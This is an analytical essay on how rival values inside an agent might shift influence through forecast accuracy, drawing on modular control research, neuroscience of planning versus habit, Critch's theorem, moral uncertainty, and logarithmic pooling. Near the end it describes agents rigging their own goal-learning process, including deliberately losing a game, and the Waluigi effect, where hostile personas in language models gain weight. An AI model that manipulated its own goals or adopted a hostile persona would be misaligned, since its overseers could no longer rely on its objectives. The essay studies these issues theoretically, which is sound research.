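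In another experiment, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright using a motor too weak to lift it directly. One module learned to predict the pendulum's motion near the bottom, and another learned to predict it near the top. At the bottom, the first module's controller pushed the pendulum away from rest. As the pendulum rose, the second module began to predict better than the first, took control and held the pendulum still. Both modules were trained on the same reward, which increased with the height of the pendulum's tip and decreased with the force used, although an observer might have thought they had opposite aims.

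A version with four modules shows how separate world models can arise and disappear. With a single pendulum, in most runs two modules learned similar models of its motion near the bottom, and the other two learned the same model of its motion near the top. Doya and colleagues then alternated this pendulum with a lighter one that was ten times as long. Performance fell at first, but the modules gradually specialised in one pendulum or the other, and the agent learned to swing up both. Modules that learn from the same experience therefore tend to reach the same beliefs unless something leads them to specialise. If the neighbour's gardening and housekeeping values both learned from the same summers, they might well reach the same forecast of rain.

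In these agents, control depends on how accurately each module predicts, but the modules don't have rival values. When a module loses control to a better predictor, the agent gets more of its only reward, whereas Bob's house gets less attention when weight shifts from him to Alice.

*MOSAIC for Multiple-Reward Environments* (Sugimoto, Haruno and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that comes closer to having rival values. The reward was sometimes highest when a pendulum leaned left and sometimes when it leaned right, and a wind sometimes pushed the pendulum down. One set of modules predicted the pendulum's motion, a second predicted the immediate reward, and a third chose the actions. An action module gained control if it predicted the coming rewards accurately. A module that had learned while leaning left was rewarded most would predict badly once leaning right was rewarded most, and another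 would take over. Alice, by contrast, would still care about the garden even if someone started paying the robot to clean the house.

Sugimoto and colleagues avoid tying each controller to one model of the world. They imagine a robot that plays both tennis and squash, and ask whether it should have to relearn from scratch to play tennis with a squash racket. If every module combined one kind of motion with one kind of reward, ten of each would require 100 modules, but learning them separately would take only 20 predictors. For the same reason, an agent with several values benefits if it can apply the same knowledge to all of them. The neighbour can use the same understanding of the weather to decide when to water the tomatoes and when to hang out the washing.

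### Planning and habit in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for something similar in people. They distinguish model-based control, which plans with a model of the world, from model-free control, which repeats whatever has led to reward in the past. A driver who hears that a bridge on the way home has closed would take another road under model-based control, but drive to the bridge out of habit under model-free control. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control* proposes that the brain has a separate system for each and, when they disagree, mainly follows the one it judges more accurate.

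*Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (2014) reports evidence for this kind of arbitration. Two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked how reliable each system's predictions were and how the two compared. The connections between these regions and the areas that compute model-free values varied with the degree of model-based control. This suggests that the brain favours planning partly by restraining the habit system.

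*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* uses the same approach to measuring reliability. The agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of each system's recent prediction errors. After an error of size |δ|,

change in Ω = η × (|δ| − Ω)

reliability = (largest possible error − Ω) / largest possible error.

The learning rate η determines how much the latest error counts toward a system's average error. Suppose errors range from 0 to 1, η is 0.1, and a system's average error is 0.2, so its reliability is 0.8. If it then makes the worst possible error, its average rises to 0.28 and its reliability falls to 0.72. Under Critch's rule, a principal who made an error that large would lose all their weight. The two systems also estimate the same values and differ only in their errors, so they are more like two advisers to one owner than like two owners.

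*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the difficulty of planning matters too. Twenty-four adults, 22 of them in a brain scanner, made two choices in a row to win silver, red or blue tokens. The cash value of each colour changed from trial to trial, so a habit of going for red tokens could become a mistake. In some blocks of trials, one result of a first choice had a 90% chance of happening. In others, two results were equally likely, which made the planning system's predictions unreliable. The second choice had either two options or four.

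People planned more when they had more options, contrary to what Kim and colleagues expected, but they fell back on habit when the results of their choices were also hard to predict. Accuracy alone therefore did not determine which system had control. Under Critch's formula, by contrast, having interests that are hard to plan for does not reduce an owner's weight.

The brain also may not keep the two systems separate. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) found that both planning and habit influenced people's choices. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that earlier work had linked to model-free learning, reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Daw and colleagues saw this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner. If the predictions are already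 mixed at this stage, it is harder to treat them as coming from two parties with their own beliefs.

*Value signals guide abstraction during learning* extends arbitration beyond planning and habit. It models a learner as several "experts", each representing the task differently, and gives more control to those with smaller recent errors in predicting reward. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* uses arbitration between planning and habit to study how their balance goes wrong in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

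*Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* fits several models to the choices of monkeys, which could learn the value of the things they saw or the value of the actions they took. Some models give these two kinds of learning fixed weights, and others adjust the weights after every trial according to reliability. The measures of reliability it compares include the size of the error in predicting reward and the value of the chosen option. A system could score well on the second measure by expecting a large reward, even if its expectations were often wrong. "Reliability" in this research therefore does not always mean accuracy, and a shift of control towards the more "reliable" system need not follow a likelihood ratio.

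In all of these experiments, the competing systems pursue the same rewards. Planning and habit may favour different buttons in the token task, but both systems value nine cents more than one. Testing whether rival values come with separate beliefs would require two values that conflict, such as money for oneself and money for a friend, and a way to measure the prediction tied to each about the same event. Researchers could then check whether the value with the better forecast gained influence over later choices.

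### Evidence from trained networks

No one seems to have published such a test on a trained network, including a language model. Designers divided the modular agents into modules before training, so these agents do not show whether ordinary training would produce values with separate world models in a network without such divisions.

Shards that share a world model can also promote different outcomes, so finding parts of a network that do this would not show that they hold separate beliefs. If one part gained influence during training, that would not show that better prediction was the cause, because reinforcement strengthens whatever leads to reward, and accurate forecasts often help to earn rewards. An experimenter would have to vary accuracy while keeping reward the same. For instance, two parts could recommend actions that earned equal rewards, while only one of them correctly predicted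 some unrelated event. If that part then gained influence, its accuracy would explain the gain, since the rewards were equal.

The way deep networks learn gives some reason to expect the values inside one agent to share beliefs. They build complex concepts out of simpler ones and reuse them for many purposes. If a network uses the same concepts to represent its expectations and its goals, a change in one concept will affect several goals at once. For example, a change in the neighbour's idea of a storm would affect what she expected for both her roof and her tomatoes.

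Language models are a more complicated case because they learn to continue texts by people with many different beliefs and aims. A model can better predict what an anxious gardener will write next if it represents both the gardener's fear of a dry summer and the wish to save the tomatoes. A model could therefore contain many pairs of beliefs and aims, much like those in Critch's mixture. An ideal predictor would use Bayes' rule to infer what kind of author wrote a text as it read more of it.

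But this update favors the kind of author most likely to have written the text, even if that author was wrong about the world. Suppose a text forecasts a dry week and then describes a wet one. The forecast is evidence that the author expected dry weather, so the model should give more probability to that kind of author. Critch's rule would reduce the weight of a principal who had made the same mistake.

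A model's ability to write as an anxious gardener also doesn't show whether the gardener's aims affect the model's choices when it acts as an agent. A direct test would put the model in charge of both a garden and a house, have it argue for each, and record what it predicted about the weather each time. After a week of rain, the experimenter would check whether the model had shifted towards the garden by more than the rain's effect on the two jobs could explain.

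## What follows if each value has its own world model

Suppose a test like this found separate forecasts, and the agent follows a policy that was Pareto-optimal for its values at the start. Critch's theorem then applies with values in place of owners. As evidence comes in, the agent's priorities among its values change, even though the values themselves stay the same.

### A cautious value that loses influence

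The neighbour is clearing her gutters from an old ladder. She values avoiding injury (caution) and getting jobs done (the task value). Caution's forecast is that the ladder will slip on 30% of climbs, and the task value's forecast is 1%. The true rate is 5%, so caution's forecast is six times the true rate and the task value's is a fifth of it. Neither forecast changes with experience.

Each safe climb multiplies the ratio of caution's weight to the task value's weight by 0.7 / 0.99, or about 0.71. Each slip multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.01, or 30. If the two values start with equal weights, caution's share of the total changes as follows.

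| What has happened | Caution's share of the weight |
| --- | --- |
| nothing yet | 50% |
| ten safe climbs | 3% |
| ten safe climbs, then a slip | 48% |
| twenty safe climbs | 0.1% |
| twenty safe climbs, then a slip | 3% |

One slip cancels the effect of about ten safe climbs. A slip after ten safe climbs therefore almost restores caution's original influence, but a slip after twenty only returns it to where it stood after ten. At the true slip rate of 5%, she has a 60% chance of ten safe climbs in a row and a 36% chance of twenty. By the log-odds calculation, caution gains influence in the long run only if the ladder slips on more than about 9% of climbs. A hundred climbs with five slips would leave the odds against caution at about 8 million to 1.

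The same weights also apply to decisions unrelated to ladders. Suppose both values come with the same forecast about fires. Fitting a smoke alarm would add 3 to expected utility under caution and subtract 1 under the task value, because the job takes an afternoon. With equal weights, she fits the alarm. After four safe climbs, caution's weight has fallen to 20%, so the weighted gain is 0.6, the weighted loss is 0.8, and she doesn't fit it.

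What happened on the ladder doesn't affect how likely a fire is or how bad it would be. Caution still lost influence over the alarm, because its world model made a poor forecast about ladders. A value can lose influence this way regardless of its merit.

On any question where the two forecasts agree, the neighbour acts as if her utility function were

ω × U(caution) + (1 − ω) × U(task),

where ω is caution's current share. Over ten safe climbs ω falls from 0.5 to 0.03, while U(caution) and U(task) stay exactly as they were. A friend might say that she had become reckless. But she would have had no reason to prevent this change in advance, because the original policy already included it, and fixing the weights would have lowered the weighted sum that the policy maximised.

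### Evidence about which values are right

The neighbour also behaves exactly like a single agent who is unsure which of two utility functions is right. In terms of Critch's mixture, she starts with a 50% probability that caution's utility function is right and the ladder slips on 30% of climbs, and a 50% probability that the task value's is right and the ladder slips on 1%. Ten safe climbs reduce the first probability to 3%. Her choices therefore can't show whether her values are gaining and losing influence according to how well they predict, or she is learning which utility function is right.

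Strangely, before deciding about the smoke alarm, she would have a reason to climb the ladder a few times just to see whether it slipped.

Critch connects this second description to moral realism, the view that there are facts about what is right. The hidden coin then stands for a fact that determines both how the world works and which utility function one ought to pursue. He finds this reading a bit unnatural, because he invented the coin for the proof and because many people consider it a basic confusion to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. Yet people often report that observing the world has answered a moral question for them. Critch suggests that if someone's mind roughly followed a Pareto-optimal policy for several pairs of beliefs and values, a shift towards one utility function might feel like "finding an answer".

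After her tenth climb, the neighbour might be convinced that she used to care too much about safety. She has learned only about the ladder, and Critch's suggestion would explain her conviction without assuming there was a moral fact for her to discover.

In *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, Hänni and Popper (2023) treat the moral theories that a person finds plausible as subagents, and use the framework of Desai and colleagues to justify updating the theories' weights by Bayes' rule. In their single-decision example, someone gives a 20% probability to a theory on which animals' welfare counts as much as people's, and 80% to one on which it doesn't count. Eating meat benefits the person by 10 and harms the animal by 100, so its value is −90 under the first theory and 10 under the second. The weighted average is −10, so the person abstains.

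Suppose the theories came with different forecasts about the meat trade. The first gave a 75% chance that sales would fall this year, the second gave 25%, and sales rose. The weight of the first theory drops from 20% to about 8%, and the weighted average rises to about 2, so the person eats the meat. But sales figures are no evidence about whether an animal's suffering matters. The update makes more sense when a theory itself implies the forecast. For example, if a moral code rests on the claim that a god answers prayers, unanswered prayers count against the code.

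Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* describes a different arrangement, in which imaginary representatives of each theory bargain using shares of the person's resources, in proportion to how probable the person thinks each theory is. The sales figures would then shift resources only if the person saw them as a reason to doubt the theory.

People also change their moral views without observing anything new. Critch told Filan that thinking alone can resolve some ethical questions, and gave the example of John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which we ask what we would consider fair if we might turn out to be anyone. The likelihoods stay the same while a person thinks, so the formula predicts no shift. Critch called this a major shortcoming of the framework. At best, the hidden coin could explain only the changes in moral views that follow new evidence.

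### Whether the premises fit inner values

The theorem describes Pareto-optimal policies, but it gives no reason to expect an agent's values to follow one. Alice and Bob chose their policy in a shop, knowing each other's beliefs, but there is no such moment in the neighbour's life. Her caution may date from a childhood fall and her pleasure in finished jobs from her first house, so nothing fixes the starting weights or when to start counting the evidence. If we start with equal weights after the tenth safe climb instead of before the first, caution has 50% of the weight at that point instead of 3%.

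Training does not fill this gap, because it rewards actual outcomes, whereas Pareto optimality depends on each value's own forecasts. Suppose that after ten climbs the neighbour has to decide whether to fit the smoke alarm and whether to order a full inspection of her wiring. The inspection scores 1 on caution and −3 on the task value, because it would delay her other jobs by weeks. With fixed equal weights, she fits the alarm and skips the inspection, however often the ladder has slipped. Under the Pareto-optimal policy that starts from equal weights, she fits the alarm only if the ladder has slipped at least once, and orders the inspection only if it has slipped at least twice.

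| Policy | Caution and task value expect, by their own forecasts | Caution and task value expect, at the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fixed equal weights | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Pareto-optimal | 3.77, −0.11 | 1.29, −0.66 |

Judged by its own forecasts, each value does better under the Pareto-optimal policy, but at the true rate the total utility falls from 2 to 0.63. A training process that rewarded the sum of the two utilities would therefore push the neighbour towards fixed weights. It would also reward accurate forecasts, since they help her decide when to climb, but it wouldn't reward giving control of the smoke alarm to whichever value had the better forecast about ladders.

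The value that loses influence must also keep following the policy. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, which applies the theorem to a coalition choosing its own policy, assumes that the members have solved bargaining and commitment. Values inside an agent may not have solved them. If some situations activate a value strongly, as shard theory holds, fear could make the neighbour freeze at the top of the ladder however little weight the policy gives to caution. Critch and Russell leave aside principals who keep active control of the agent, and values inside an agent may be such principals.

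Perhaps inner values instead reach a new compromise for each decision. Hänni and Popper show that such compromises may be inefficient when taken together. In their example, two theories use the Nash solution, which picks the option with the highest product of their gains. In one decision, either the first theory gets 1 or the second gets 1. In another, either the first gets 2 or the second gets 1. The Nash solution is a fair coin toss each time, so over both decisions the first theory expects 1.5 and the second expects 1. Letting the second theory win the first decision and the first theory win the second would give them 2 and 1, which is better for the first theory and no worse for the second. Values that bargain over each decision separately can therefore miss Pareto optimality even when their beliefs agree.

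### Values that steer the evidence

A value with some control over the agent might also influence what the agent observes or believes. Critch's model clearly separates the machine from its environment, which he lists as one of the model's limitations. The principals in his model are also outside the machine, whereas inner values are part of it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a related danger in agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10, against 1 for medicine. If the parents are sure to agree, either gives the same answer and the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the world. But if the child already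 knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a process riggable if the agent's actions can change the goal it should expect to end up with.

Critch's hidden coin is uninfluenceable because it lands before the agent acts, and no action can change the result. From equal weights, the mixture gives a 15.5% chance of a slip, which would raise caution's share to 97%, and an 84.5% chance of a safe climb, which would lower it to 41%. Weighted by those chances, caution's expected share is 50%, the same as before. By the mixture's own probabilities, no action changes either value's expected share.

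A real mind might be easier to manipulate. Suppose the neighbour climbs only on calm days, when caution's forecast of a slip is 5% and the task value's is still 1%. Ten safe climbs should then leave caution with about 40% of the weight, but if she treats them as ordinary climbs, its share falls to 3%. Her choice of days would have given the task value nearly all the influence, though its forecast was not much better than caution's. The formula avoids this error only if the likelihoods account for the conditions she chose.

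Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with a riggable process may knowingly choose a policy that is worse for every goal it might have, just to affect which goal it ends up with. A process that is not riggable can still cause problems. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines which side an agent will play in a chess game, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the opposing side to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is not riggable. But the agent has a reason to make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

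### Pooling the beliefs first

The neighbour could protect caution by combining the two forecasts into one and giving her values fixed weights. She would then fit the smoke alarm whatever happened on the ladder. Each value would lose the gain that its original forecast predicted from the bet, which is 0.77 for caution and 0.89 for the task value in the two-decision example. Alice and Bob similarly lose 7 units each if they average their beliefs and halve the cake.

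This drawback matters less inside one agent. Alice and Bob may need a bet to keep them from buying separate robots. The neighbour's values can't separate in that way, so she doesn't need such a bet unless a neglected value can disrupt her plans. She also has access to both forecasts. It is less plausible that she has learned all she can from comparing them than that two people have.

Pooling protects caution's weight, but it does not guarantee a good forecast. Suppose she starts with the average of the two forecasts, 15.5%, and shifts it towards whichever has predicted better. After ten safe climbs, her forecast of a slip is 1.9%, well below the true 5%, because neither original forecast allowed for a rate in between. If wearing a helmet lowers her utility by 1 unit but saves 40 units when the ladder slips, she should wear it at the true rate, but her forecast leads her to go without it.

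If she took a geometric average of the two forecasts, she would put the chance of a slip at 6.2% on every climb. That is close to the truth here, but no number of safe climbs would change it. She would do better to start by giving some probability to every rate between 1% and 30%, and let the evidence narrow the range.

### Composing agents by logarithmic pooling

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use geometric averaging to combine whole agents, including their goals. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and in their main results the agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. They chose the logarithm because the standard training of language models maximises the log-probability of the training text. Two agents P₁ and P₂ with weights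 β and 1 − β form the composite

P(o) = P₁(o)^β × P₂(o)^(1 − β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called logarithmic pooling, because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Many neural networks compute their output probabilities from a set of scores, and splitting those scores into a sum of parts is equivalent to splitting the network's output into a logarithmic pool.

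A member gains from joining if its average utility is higher under the composite's probabilities than under its own:

gain for member i = (average of log Pᵢ under P) − (average of log Pᵢ under Pᵢ).

Suppose two parts of the neighbour both favour spending Saturday reading. The gardening part gives reading a probability of 89.9%, gardening 10% and housework 0.1%. The housekeeping part gives reading 89.9%, housework 10% and gardening 0.1%. With equal weights, the composite gives reading 97.8% and the other two 1.1% each. Each part's average utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20, because the composite is more likely to do what both parts like best.

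Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist whenever there are at least three possible outcomes, but never when there are only two. With two outcomes, the composite's probability for each lies between the members' own. If one member gives reading 90% and the other gives it 60%, the first ends up with less of what it favours. If the members favour different outcomes, both end up with less. Even with three or more outcomes, some sets of agents are incompatible, and at least one of them loses whatever the weights. When a member does gain, its own parts may not. The gardening part might benefit from joining, for example, while a subagent within it that cares only about roses does not.

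They also prove that no group can gain from a linear pool, which averages the probabilities themselves, unless some member loses. They compare linear pooling to drawing lots for a dictator, because picking a member at random and letting it act samples from the average. Critch's mixture is also linear, but this result does not contradict his theorem. His robot never sees the coin, so it has to choose actions that score well on average over both owners. The two papers also use different baselines. Critch compares the bet on the cake with other policies for a shared robot, while Lee and colleagues compare a pool with each member having sole control. By that second standard, both owners lose from the bet, since each expects 27 from it but would expect 30 with sole control of the robot.

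When the members of a logarithmic pool learn that some outcomes are impossible, their weights stay the same, as with Dietrich's geometric average. In Critch's mixture, the same news would shift weight towards the member who had expected it. If a member of a logarithmic pool gives an outcome zero probability, the whole group does too, whereas a principal in Critch's mixture who gives zero probability to something that happens loses all influence.

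The biggest difference is that Critch keeps beliefs and utilities separate. In the ladder example, caution forecasts a 30% chance of a slip and the task value forecasts 1%. If we read these forecasts as preferences, slips have higher utility for caution than for the task value. A value that assigns low utility to slips must also give them a low probability, so it cannot forecast that they are likely. Lee and colleagues begin with a more general definition that allows an agent's utilities to differ from its beliefs, but their main theorems and their results on language models assume that the two match.

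Those results concern the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make hostile behaviour easier to elicit. Lee and colleagues treat the model as a logarithmic pool of personas, including a benevolent one called Luigi and an opposed one called Waluigi. They prove that if Luigi's weight rises while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, either opposed personas must gain weight or other personas that tend to favour the same outcomes as Luigi must lose some. Suppose, for example, that Waluigi's preferences are the exact reverse of Luigi's and that a third persona gives every outcome the same probability. If Luigi gains 5 percentage points of weight and the model's behaviour does not change, Waluigi must also gain 5 and the third persona must lose 10.

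The special case that the paper emphasises needs a small correction. It assumes that Waluigi is the only opposed persona and that none of the others loses weight. Luigi and Waluigi would then both gain weight without any persona losing it, which is impossible because the weights must add up to 1. The conclusion does hold if the extra weight comes from personas that are neutral towards Luigi, as in the simple case.

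A further theorem shows that, for a small change of a given size, deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone. Both results rely on approximations for small changes, and Lee and colleagues warn that the personas are components of a mathematical model and need not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained network. If real networks behave this way, a value could gain weight because training strengthened its opposite, even if its world model had not predicted anything better.
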